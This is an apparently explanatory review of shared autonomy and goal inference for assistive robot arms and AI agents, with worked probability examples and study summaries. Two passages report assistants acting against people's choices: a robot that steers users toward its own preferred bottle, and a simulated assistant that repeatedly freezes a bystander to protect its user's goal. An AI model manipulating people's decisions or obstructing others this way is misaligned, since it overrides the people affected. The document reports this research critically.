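Suppose the cup and the bowl are both 40 cm ahead of the gripper, with the cup 10 cm to the left and the bowl 10 cm to the right, and the machine assigns them equal probability of being the person's goal. If we judge moves only by distance travelled, three 10 cm moves compare as follows.

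| Next 10 cm | Total distance if the person wants the cup | Total distance if the person wants the bowl | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 41.6 cm | 41.6 cm | 41.6 cm |
| Toward the cup | 41.2 cm | 42.7 cm | 42.0 cm |
| Toward the bowl | 42.7 cm | 41.2 cm | 42.0 cm |

Moving straight ahead has the lowest expected cost, even though it is not the best move for either object. It brings the gripper 9.6 cm closer to both, so almost none of the movement is wasted. A predict-then-act system with a threshold of 0.8 would still be waiting. If the probability that the person wants the cup rises above about 0.74, heading for the cup becomes the best of the three moves. Moving straight ahead also becomes less useful as the gripper advances. After 30 cm, another 10 cm brings it only about 4 cm closer to each object, but by then the person has had more chances to show which one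 they want.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) proves that the machine's share of control should fall as uncertainty about the goal rises, given certain assumptions about how the value of help changes with its amount. This result fits cases where different goals call for different movements. If the cup were on the far left and the bowl on the far right, moving toward one would mean moving away from the other, so minimizing expected cost would also give the arm little reason to move. But when the same movement serves every goal, the machine doesn't need to hold back because it is uncertain which goal the person has.

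Farhadi and colleagues built a system that trains the goal inference and the blending rule together. The rule considers the probability of every possible goal, as well as constraints such as nearby obstacles. Its improvement over rules that use only the most probable goal should be largest when the possible goals need very different amounts of help, and in theory there is no improvement when they all need the same amount. In tests, the system's success rate was 6.3% higher than that of earlier learned methods, and 13.1% higher in complex settings with several targets.

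### Faster help that people did not always prefer

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with predict-then-act in three user studies. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics steered a robot arm to grasp one of three objects. They finished faster and gave less input with hindsight optimization than with a system that predicted a goal and then blended their input with its own. But their ratings were mixed, because some felt they were giving up control in exchange for speed.

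The second was the marshmallow-eating task that Newman and colleagues recorded. Predict-then-act took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and assisted only 31% of the time. The three bites were close together on one plate, so most early movements fit all of them, and people had to do most of the steering and switching between joystick settings themselves. Hindsight optimization could help before the goal was clear because it did not have to settle on one bite first.

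This study also included direct control, with no help, and full autonomy. Participants tended to prefer direct control to full autonomy, even though direct control was worse on every objective measure. A cost function that counts only time and effort would not predict this preference. These participants were able-bodied and used the arm for a short session, so they had less to gain from autonomy than someone who would otherwise depend on a caregiver. But the disabled people interviewed about assistive arms also wanted to stay in control, which suggests that the preference is not just a product of the laboratory. A designer could add a penalty to the cost function for taking control away from the person, though its size would have to vary between users.

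In the third study, 28 people wrapped gifts alongside a robot that needed some of the same objects. The robot had to predict which object the person would use next and stay out of the way. Hindsight optimization led to fewer collisions and less idle time than predict-then-act.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

A machine that uses hindsight optimization never has a reason to ask a question, because the method assumes that the machine will learn the person's goal after its next step anyway. Asking would only take the person's time and effort. The same assumption can make the machine wait too long before an action that is hard to undo, such as pouring a drink, because waiting one more step always seems enough to learn the goal. The full POMDP does not make this assumption, and neither do assistance games, in which a person and a machine pursue a goal that only the person knows.

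*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a simpler rule that lets the machine ask questions. The machine calculates the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting, and chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose the arm can fetch the cup or the bowl, and p is the probability it assigns to the more likely object. Fetching the right object is worth 10 and fetching the wrong one −20. Doing nothing is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 3.

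The expected value of acting is 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, which is above zero when p is more than 2/3. If the person answers the question correctly, the arm fetches the right object, so asking is worth 10 − 3 = 7 whatever the value of p. Acting is worth more than 7 only when p is above 0.9. After one left push, the probability that the person wants the cup is 0.88, so acting is worth 6.4 and the arm should ask. After two, the probability is 0.98, so acting is worth more than 9 and the arm should fetch the cup without asking.

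The effort of answering a question depends heavily on the person. Someone who can speak may answer in a second, while someone who uses a sip-and-puff device may have to work through a menu. The table shows how the best choice changes as that effort increases.

| Cost of a question | Value of asking | Act when p is above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 9 | 1 | 0.70 | Ask |
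| 12 | −2 | 0.67 | Do nothing |

As the penalty for asking a question rises, the machine should act on weaker evidence. If the penalty is above 10, it should never ask. At 9, the arm would fetch the cup after a single push and be wrong about 12% of the time. People who find it hardest to answer questions would therefore get more wrong guesses under this rule, and may also find it hardest to correct them.

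Horvitz's own example differs because the person may not want any help. LookOut, a program built at Microsoft Research, read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

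Here a question is wasted if the person doesn't want the service. With the same numbers, and with p now the probability that they do want it, asking is worth 10p − 3. The program should do nothing when p is below 0.3, ask when it is between 0.3 and 0.85, and act when it is above 0.85. If a question reduces the value by 7 instead of 3, asking is never the best choice, and the program should act when p is above 2/3 and otherwise do nothing.

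The values also depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the value of an unwanted action drops from −20 to −40, the threshold probability above which acting is better than doing nothing rises from 2/3 to 0.8. A rushed user loses more when the program fails to offer help they want. If only the value of that failure changes, from 0 to −10, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 0.5. LookOut let users set these values themselves, or set the thresholds directly.

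LookOut also adjusted when it offered help and how much. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut delayed its offers to match. If it could not identify the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant day, week or month and let the user fill in the rest. As when the gripper moves toward both objects, the program does the part of the task that is useful under any of the likely goals.

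The rule depends on an accurate starting probability. When the person wants a telephone that is missing from the machine's list, the machine may give the cup a probability of 0.99. It then calculates that acting is worth 9.7, when the real result will be −20, and it doesn't ask because its estimate leaves almost no uncertainty to resolve. Even when it does ask, the question has to allow for "neither", or the person can't answer correctly.

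### Whether inference makes a better teammate

A machine that acts on its guesses will sometimes be wrong, so it might be better to wait until the person's choice is clear. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) tested this in an online game with 196 participants. Each participant worked with a virtual robot to clear five or six tasks from a screen as quickly as possible. Either could do some tasks alone, while others needed both at once. The participant clicked on a task and their character moved toward it.

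Each participant played with three kinds of robot. The fixed robot kept to its original plan unless that became impossible. The reactive robot made a new plan each time the participant's character reached a task. The predictive robot made a new plan while the character was still moving. For half of the participants, the predictive robot was told which task they had clicked on. For the other half, it inferred the task from the character's movement, using Bayes' rule and a Boltzmann-rational model.

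The robot that had to infer the task got it wrong about 27% of the time. Teams still finished 0.47 seconds faster with it than with the reactive robot, and 0.52 seconds faster with the reactive robot than with the fixed one. With a robot that had perfect knowledge of the task, teams finished 0.69 seconds faster than with the reactive robot, so inferring the task achieved roughly two thirds of the possible gain.

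Participants rated each robot on a 7-point scale for trust, capability, fluency, contribution to the team and how well it understood their goals. Averaged over these measures, the inferring robot scored 0.91 points higher than the reactive one, and the robot with perfect knowledge scored 1.44 points higher. Participants' preference for the predictive robots also grew as they played more rounds.

Wrong guesses did little harm in this game, because the robot could change direction and lose only a little time. They may even have helped occasionally. The inferring robot completed slightly more of the single-person tasks than the one with perfect knowledge, and Liu and colleagues speculate that its errors led it to do other useful work. A 27% error rate would be much more serious for a robot arm, which can't undo knocking over a glass. Participants also clicked instead of steering, and the software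 moved their character along a curved path that the researchers had designed to make inference harder.

People gave the predictive robot higher trust ratings, but they could not accept or reject its guesses in the game, so the game provides no evidence on whether they would have relied on it at the right times.

### Shared autonomy in 2026

Recent systems can avoid a fixed list of goals by letting the user say what they want. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The model handles the approach to an object, which it usually does well. It is less reliable at contact, when a small error can make the robot miss or drop the object. The system therefore hands control to the user when a camera on the robot's wrist indicates that contact is near and the model is about to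 open or close the gripper. The user can also take over at any time by moving the joystick.

During these handovers, the system treats the joystick input as a noisy measurement of the movement the person intends. It uses Bayes' rule to combine this measurement with the range of movements that are plausible under the model, rather than averaging the two commands. If the model allows either route around the bowl, a push to the left makes the left-hand route more probable. In a test with a grape and a drawer, this method produced significantly shorter paths than linear blending.

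Seventeen able-bodied novices used the full system to rearrange a table to match a picture. They had seven minutes to open a drawer and put four objects in their places. On average they completed 91.3% of the steps, compared with 96.3% using the joystick alone and 13.7% when the model had full control and they could only give it spoken instructions. The system took slightly longer than the joystick (325 seconds compared with 306) but needed active input for only 56.5% of that time. People who were slow with the joystick gained the most.

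Participants rated the system as quicker, easier and less work than the joystick, although it was slower on average. They were more willing to use it again, but they trusted it less and gave it lower scores for doing what they wanted. Some of its errors came from getting the task wrong, and small corrections cannot reliably fix those. In one run, the user had opened the drawer and asked for the grape to go inside, but the arm stayed at the drawer until the user steered it away.

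## How people adapt to a machine that is guessing their goal

Most methods for inferring goals assume that people steer as they would without the machine's help. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, call this the stationarity assumption. Under it, a push on the joystick depends on the person's goal and on where the robot arm is, but not on how the arm has been responding.

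The assumption lets a designer record people steering without help, fit β to the recordings and use that value in the assisted system. It also avoids a circular problem. If people adapt to the help, the machine needs a model of how they adapt, but how they adapt depends on the help, which depends on the machine's model.

People can see the arm moving differently from how they pushed it. In response, they may learn to use the help or to work against it, push in a way that makes their goal clearer, or change their minds about what they want.

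### Learning how the assistance behaves

Aronson and Short had 24 people play a one-minute computer game in which they steered a spiked ball with the arrow keys to pop drifting bubbles. The ball's speed made precise control difficult. Each person played once with direct control and once with an equal blend of their command and the machine's. In a third game, the machine had full control and used the key presses only as evidence of which bubble the player wanted.

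Players popped more bubbles at each higher level of assistance, and they also played differently. The researchers asked about strategy after each game and sorted the answers into themes. The table shows how many of the 24 players' answers fit some of these themes.

| Strategy | Direct control | Equal blend | Machine in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific technique, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
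| Heading for clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving as little input as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The key presses matched these accounts. Players changed direction less with the blend than with direct control, and least when the machine was in control. Many players using the blend aimed roughly and left the fine movements to the machine. Some concluded that any key would do when the machine was in control. This was reasonable, since the ball didn't seem to respond to them, but it made their key presses almost useless as evidence of what they wanted.

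In a second study, 30 passers-by in a public walkway used a joystick to pick up one of two cups of candy with a robot arm. The assistance pulled the arm toward three points around the cups, never toward the cups themselves, so someone who ignored it when steering would have missed. When the person's input and the assistance had equal weight, people still grasped a cup in 42 of 120 attempts.

Each person then made four more attempts, at a difficulty based on their earlier results. The 16 people with fewer than two successes got 80% of the control and a slower arm, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five with three or four successes got only 20% of the control and a faster arm, and still succeeded in 10 of 20. Everyone managed at least one grasp.

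People did slightly better in the second half of each set of four attempts. But every group had the misleading assistance, so some of this improvement may have come from getting used to the arm. The participants' descriptions are better evidence that they were learning how the assistance behaved. Several looked for a position where the arm would stay put, and one first moved it around just to see how it responded. A goal-inference method would have treated those first movements as attempts to reach something.

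These results imply that the likelihood P(u | g) should be P(u | g, h), where h is the help the person has received and expects to receive. Suppose someone wants to reach a telephone that is between a cup on the left and a bowl on the right, and all three are on the machine's list of possible goals. The arm drifts right, toward the bowl, so the person pushes left to stay on course. A machine that relies on the stationarity assumption counts this push as evidence for the cup. If the arm then moves left, the person has to push right, and the machine counts that as evidence for the bowl.

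Good assistance can also weaken the machine's evidence about the person's goal. Someone who has learned that the arm handles the fine positioning may steer only roughly, which does not distinguish the cup from a glass beside it. A β fitted to the same person's unassisted steering would then be too high, making the machine too confident in its guess.

Adaptation often helps the person, though. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) tested a mobile robot that people controlled at home with their muscle signals. By the final day, shared autonomy was faster than steering without help, and people rated it more usable, with a similar workload. Its benefits grew as users learned what the assistance could do, so a one-session test may underestimate its value.

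### Acting so as to be understood

People who know that a machine is watching can also choose actions that make their goal clearer. Assistance games include this possibility. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define one as a game between a person and a robot with the following parts:

- a set of states s that the world can be in
- a set of actions for the person, a_H, and for the robot, a_R
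- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that gives the probability of each next state
- a parameter θ that describes what the person wants and that only the person knows
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive
- a starting probability for each state and each value of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

A solution is a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), one for each player, that together earn the highest expected total reward. Because both players receive the same reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it.

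Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, which are worth 1.02, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

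A robot that expects this behaviour has to interpret the person's actions differently. One of each now means that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, rather than exactly 0.5, and two staples mean that it is below 0.45. To interpret a single action, the robot needs to know the person's whole policy, which is what they would do for every possible θ.

Even doing nothing can be informative. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here most of the ingredients the person could pick up would make the robot more likely to misjudge the recipe.

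Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person teaching a robot in a navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards. The robot learned more when the simulated person chose an instructive route than when they took the most rewarding one. The researchers concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from the behaviour that standard methods assume, but they did not test this conclusion with people. Their solutions also assume that the person and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, and a new user and a robot have not done so.

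### One round of reasoning about each other

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one round of reasoning about the other player is enough. The person's part is called pedagogic because they choose actions that teach, and the robot's part is called pragmatic because it treats those actions as chosen to inform. The method works as follows:

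1. It models a person who works alone and ignores the robot.
2. It models a robot that infers the goal from that person's actions and usually, but not always, picks the best response.
3. It models a second person, who anticipates how this robot will respond and picks the action with the best joint result.
4. The real robot interprets what the user does as if it came from this second person.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

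Someone who wants the low shape and ignores the robot always puts the third block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time. If b is the probability the robot gave the low shape beforehand, then after seeing a block at the side the robot raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest possible value, because it assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If b is 0.2, the result is only 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person cannot get the low shape.

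In the pragmatic-pedagogic version, the modelled person looks ahead. Each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. The expected scores below use a b of 0.2 and a β of 1 for the modelled robot.

| What the person wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now does better by putting the block on top, because the robot will then very likely respond correctly. A block at the side therefore signals the low shape. If the person always picks the higher-scoring action, one block is enough to identify the goal, whatever probabilities the robot started with. A less reliable person's choice is weaker evidence. At a β of 10 for the person, a block at the side raises the probability of the low shape from 0.2 to about 0.95. At a β of 1, the probability rises only to 0.31,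 and the robot still builds the tall shape.

The method can also make the robot less accurate if people don't signal. Suppose 20% of people want the low shape, and everyone acts as if the robot were absent. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot builds the low shape whenever the third block goes to the side, so it is wrong for half of the people who want the tall shape and right only 60% of the time overall. If everyone signals, the pragmatic robot is always right.

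In response to this kind of objection, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. Someone who gets the wrong shape can learn to signal, as the cup study suggests people might, but nothing they could learn would get the low shape from the ordinary robot. The results come from calculations with modelled people, so it is unknown whether real users would discover the signals. The proof also requires a separate signal for each goal, with no penalty to the person for using it. The paperclip example does not meet this requirement, because signalling there carries a penalty of 0.02.

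### When help changes the goal

The methods so far assume that people may change how they pursue a goal but not the goal itself. But a robot arm that starts moving toward one object may also make the person reconsider which object they want. This is hard to study because asking people what they want can influence what they choose.

In *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020) estimated intent from gaze. They had 99 participants choose among three bins of unfamiliar candy, which a robot arm then handed over. The researchers used a discreet eye tracker instead of the usual wearable one and advertised the experiment as a "handover game". Participants kept the candy, so they had a reason to choose what they wanted. Each person had a practice trial, a second trial in which the robot did not move until they had chosen,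 and one experimental trial.

In the experimental trial, the robot used five seconds of each participant's gaze to rank the bins. Before participants could choose, it moved toward the highest-ranked bin for one group of 33, moved toward the lowest-ranked bin for another group, and stayed still for the rest. Participants then pressed a button to choose.

Neither movement produced a significant shift in choices compared with the group whose robot stayed still (p = 0.612 and p = 0.751). But the study was not a strong test. Gaze had predicted the chosen bin only 44% of the time in the second trial, compared with 33% for guessing, so the robot often moved toward a bin the person did not favour. A model the researchers trained afterwards reached 90% accuracy, but only about 1.5 seconds before people pressed the button.

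The comments suggest another reason the averages changed so little. One participant felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, so they switched to a different one. Another considered switching away from the bin the robot had moved toward, but stayed with it to make the robot's job easier. If some people go along with the robot and others resist, the effects can cancel out in the averages. Newman and colleagues warn that systems that anticipate people's choices may change the behaviour they are trying to predict.

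A robot can also be designed to steer people. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes one that does this when the user's choice, such as an unstable grasp, is worse than an alternative. The robot estimates the person's goal and their adaptability, α, the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal once they see what it is. It first moves toward the goal it rates higher. If the person keeps pushing toward their own goal, the robot lowers its estimate of α and moves toward that goal instead.

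The robot gives way because disagreement carries a penalty. In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32. Four steps therefore took away 1.28 points, more than the 1 point the robot would gain by reaching the better goal. Without the penalty, the robot would always have gone to the better goal, since only its own actions moved the arm.

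The researchers asked 51 people to clear two bottles from a table with the arm. Each person said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers then set the other as the better goal. After three rounds, 9 of the 16 people who used the mutually adaptive robot had ended up with the robot's choice, and 12 had taken it at least once. When the robot followed the person, only 2 of 17 changed bottles.

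People trusted the mutually adaptive robot significantly more than one that always went to its own choice, and not significantly less than one that followed them. However, the researchers describe telling only the two groups with adaptive robots that theirs had "a mind of its own", which may have made disagreement easier to accept. The better bottle was better only because the researchers had defined it that way in the robot's settings. The result shows that a robot can change people's choices without losing much trust, but the same method would also work for a robot that was wrong about which choice was better.

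This makes accuracy hard to measure. Suppose 60 out of 100 people want the cup, 40 want the bowl, and an arm always heads for the cup. It is right 60 times. If half of those who wanted the bowl settle for the cup, the records show 80 correct guesses, although the arm has inferred nothing. If the designers use those records to set the prior, the arm starts with a probability of 0.8 for the cup instead of 0.6. With β at 1, a push to the right would lower that probability to 0.35 instead of 0.17, so people who want the bowl would have to push harder.

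Designers cannot tell from a person's final choice alone whether the machine predicted it or caused it. They can check by recording what people want before the machine moves, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did, or by withholding help in some trials, as Newman and colleagues did.

### Widening the person's options

One proposed solution is to help without betting on a goal. Instead of moving the person toward the object they seem to want, the machine makes it easier for them to reach whatever they might want. Researchers measure this with empowerment, which is how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next:

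E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the person's sequence of actions from state s, and S′ is the resulting state. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which is how much you learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. For example, if a box blocks two of the four objects on a table, moving it raises the number of objects within reach from two to four, so empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2.

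Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid where a simulated person was trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. When the person started in the centre, goal inference always succeeded if it considered only two possible goals and one was right. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every square was a possible goal. Empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for goal inference with the short, correct list.

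Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would have resolved these cases and suggest combining the two approaches.

The researchers also tested a simplified version of the empowerment method with 20 people in Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could adjust the player's commands but could not see the flags. For half of the rounds, the researchers rewarded the copilot for keeping the craft in states from which random actions would lead to a wide range of positions. This copilot learned to steady the craft, and players landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% when the copilot used the same learning method without the reward.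 The test did not include a copilot that explicitly inferred the player's goal, so it does not show how empowerment compares with that approach for human players.

When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing, because a spacecraft in the air can go to many more places than one on the ground. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes the general risk that maximizing empowerment may work against a goal that limits what the person can do afterwards. Many ordinary goals, such as pouring out a drink or sending a letter, are like this.

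*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants based on language models. Its assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To find these points, the researchers used a language model to calculate the probability of the text following a given place in an existing program. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, about 6% for the version they tested with people.

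In a double-blind study, 18 programmers tried this assistant and one that limited its suggestions to 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Of the programmers, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment version. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person compared with 333) and shorter ones, and people accepted 8.1% of them compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the text they had accepted. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which differ from everyday software work. The method also still relies on a guess that text which is predictable for most programmers is what the person using the assistant wants.

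Empowering one person can also take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes to help one user while a bystander pursued goals on the same small grid. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities.

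Goal inference did so in 49% to 96%. The highest figure was for an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps, which it did repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. When the researchers instead had the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where they had previously lost, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

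## Inferring intent from words, context and past behaviour

Most of the methods so far use a person's movements to choose from a list of goals. But people usually tell AI agents what they want in words, and nobody can list everything they might ask a phone or a household robot to do. An instruction carries much more information than a push on a joystick, but people leave out what they expect the listener to fill in, so the machine has to find it elsewhere.

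### Where the missing details come from

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a phone agent to "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The wording specifies a reservation for tomorrow at a restaurant the user already goes to, and the user's stored history can identify which one. The screen shows which times are free and anything the app has already filled in, such as a table for two. The model can fill any remaining gaps from its prior about typical users, which comes from its training data and might favour dinner at about seven.

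Only the wording and the history are evidence about this particular user. The app's designers chose the pre-filled value, and the prior is based on other people. None of these sources shows how many guests are coming tomorrow.

In the notation used earlier for joystick pushes, the machine needs

P(g | w, s, h) ∝ P(w | g, s, h) P(g | s, h)

Here g is the goal in full detail, w is the wording, s is what is on the screen and h is the history. Language models usually generate a likely next step from all of their input instead of working through this calculation, so a guess based on the prior can look just like a fact from the history.

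The rule for choosing between asking and acting applies to each detail separately. With the values used earlier for the robot arm, acting was better than asking only when the machine was more than 90% sure. If 19 of the user's last 20 reservations were at the same restaurant, the agent could book it without asking. If 12 of the 20 were for two people, it should ask about the party size. But an agent with a 90% chance of being right about each of four independent details will get the whole booking right only 66% of the time.

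A separate step for inferring intent may help, but not always. *AURA* (2026) tested systems on 100 queries that hid the user's real need behind a literal question. A system that took the questions literally covered 22% of the hidden needs, an ordinary agent covered 73%, and an agent that first worked out the user's intent covered 80%. The extra step made results worse for one type of query, in which the user had an unstated goal. Its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers removed the worked examples that guided it.

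### Reading words and actions together

A person's movements can make an ambiguous instruction clear. Suppose a red cup and a bowl are on the left of a table and a blue cup is on the right. The user pushes a joystick left and says "the cup". Either cup would fit the words, but only the red cup also fits the push to the left.

| Object | Probability of a left push | Probability of saying "the cup" | Belief from the push alone | Belief from the words alone | Belief from both |
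|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Bowl | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Blue cup | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built this idea into inverse planning. Their method is pragmatic in the sense that it interprets an instruction by asking why someone would say it in that situation. It assumes that the speaker has a plan for both parties and mentions only part of it:

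1. For each possible goal, the machine plans what the person and the assistant would each do, using a Boltzmann-rational model.
2. It picks out a few important actions from the plan that the person might mention, such as picking up a key.
3. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be if they were describing those actions.
4. The machine combines this with the probability of the person's movements under the same plan and updates its belief over goals.
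5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals.

The machine doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the person's goal. If it did, it might infer from having stood still that the person had chosen a goal that needed no help.

In one test problem, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that they need three of each. In another, someone asks for a red key when the gem they are heading for requires two, and the assistant fetches both. When someone asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it picks the one that leads to both gems they might want.

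On 30 problems with doors, keys and gems, the method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and movements, compared with 0.55 from words alone and 0.31 from movements alone. People who judged the same problems averaged 0.67, and their judgments correlated with the method's at 0.93. GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could read images, scored 0.29, but it is too old to show how current models would do. The method considered only a short list of possible goals (four gems in this test and 6 to 12 tasks in a simulated household), and it could not ask questions.

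People apply similar reasoning to objects. In a game from *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), players took a key's position as a deliberate hint about which door it opened.

### Letting a language model propose the goals

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, keep the probabilistic update but use a language model to supply the goals. Their system controls a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The system uses a particle filter, and each particle is a possible goal written as an action and an object, such as "open (oven)".

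The system turns the camera images into a written description of the scene. It sends this description to the language model many times in parallel, along with the goals the user has completed or rejected, and groups together answers that mean the same thing. It stops when it estimates that a new answer would have at least a 95% chance of matching an earlier one. The estimate is

1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (number of proposals)

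Suppose the model has made 20 proposals, of which 12 are to open the oven, seven to pick up the sponge and one to push the microwave. The estimate is then 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. The system discards the microwave goal and gives the oven and sponge goals starting probabilities of 12/19 (0.63) and 7/19 (0.37).

Each push of the joystick then updates these probabilities. The likelihood of a push for a given goal is proportional to exp(β(c + 1)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the push and the movement the robot would make for that goal. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With β at 1, a push toward the sponge, at right angles to the direction of the oven, raises the probability of the sponge from 0.37 to 0.61, and a second push raises it to 0.81.

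The robot starts to help once a goal's probability passes 0.8, but its command makes up only 10% of the movement, so the user can easily override it. The system also caps each probability at 0.95. The language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes. For example, after the user opens the oven, it may propose putting food inside.

If c is below 0 for every proposed goal, the robot returns full control to the user, and the language model uses that failure when it makes its next proposals. This check for a missing goal is coarse because the user has to push more than 90 degrees away from all of the robot's suggestions to trigger it. Someone reaching past a cup for a telephone behind it would not trigger the check. The language model's regular new proposals are a better safeguard in that case, since the telephone is in view and the model may suggest it.

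Twelve people tried the system on several tabletop tasks. When the robot already had suitable skills, they succeeded more often and finished faster than with two other recent systems. One of those, CASPER, predicted a single task and carried it out, but it often predicted the wrong one, and users had to keep overriding it until it got the task right. When the new system had no skills for a scene, users had to steer the robot through the whole task the first time. The language model then used their movements to write code for the task, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded.

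Success rates and completion times were similar to those with the joystick alone, but people spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred the new system. The researchers had put markers on the objects so that the robot could identify them reliably. Objects in a user's kitchen would not have these markers.

### Learning to infer goals without labels

Calling a large model repeatedly and scoring every answer takes time. A faster option is to train one model to produce the goals and their probabilities together. But that would normally require many recordings labelled with what the person wanted, and such labels are expensive and often unreliable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, avoid labels by rewarding the model for guesses that explain what people did:

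R = Σ qᵢ [log P(a | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Each mᵢ is a guess about the person's goal or beliefs, qᵢ is the probability the model gives it, and a is the person's actions so far. The first sum is higher when the guesses make the actions likely and are plausible in themselves. A planning program or another language model estimates how likely the actions are, and a language model can also estimate how plausible the guesses are. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the guesses, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several guesses.

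The earlier cup-and-bowl example shows why the entropy matters. Each object has a prior of 0.5, and the likelihood of one left push is 0.88 if the person wants the cup and 0.12 if they want the bowl.

| Probability the model gives the cup | Reward without entropy | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| 0.88 | −1.06 | −0.69 |
| 0.50 | −1.82 | −1.12 |

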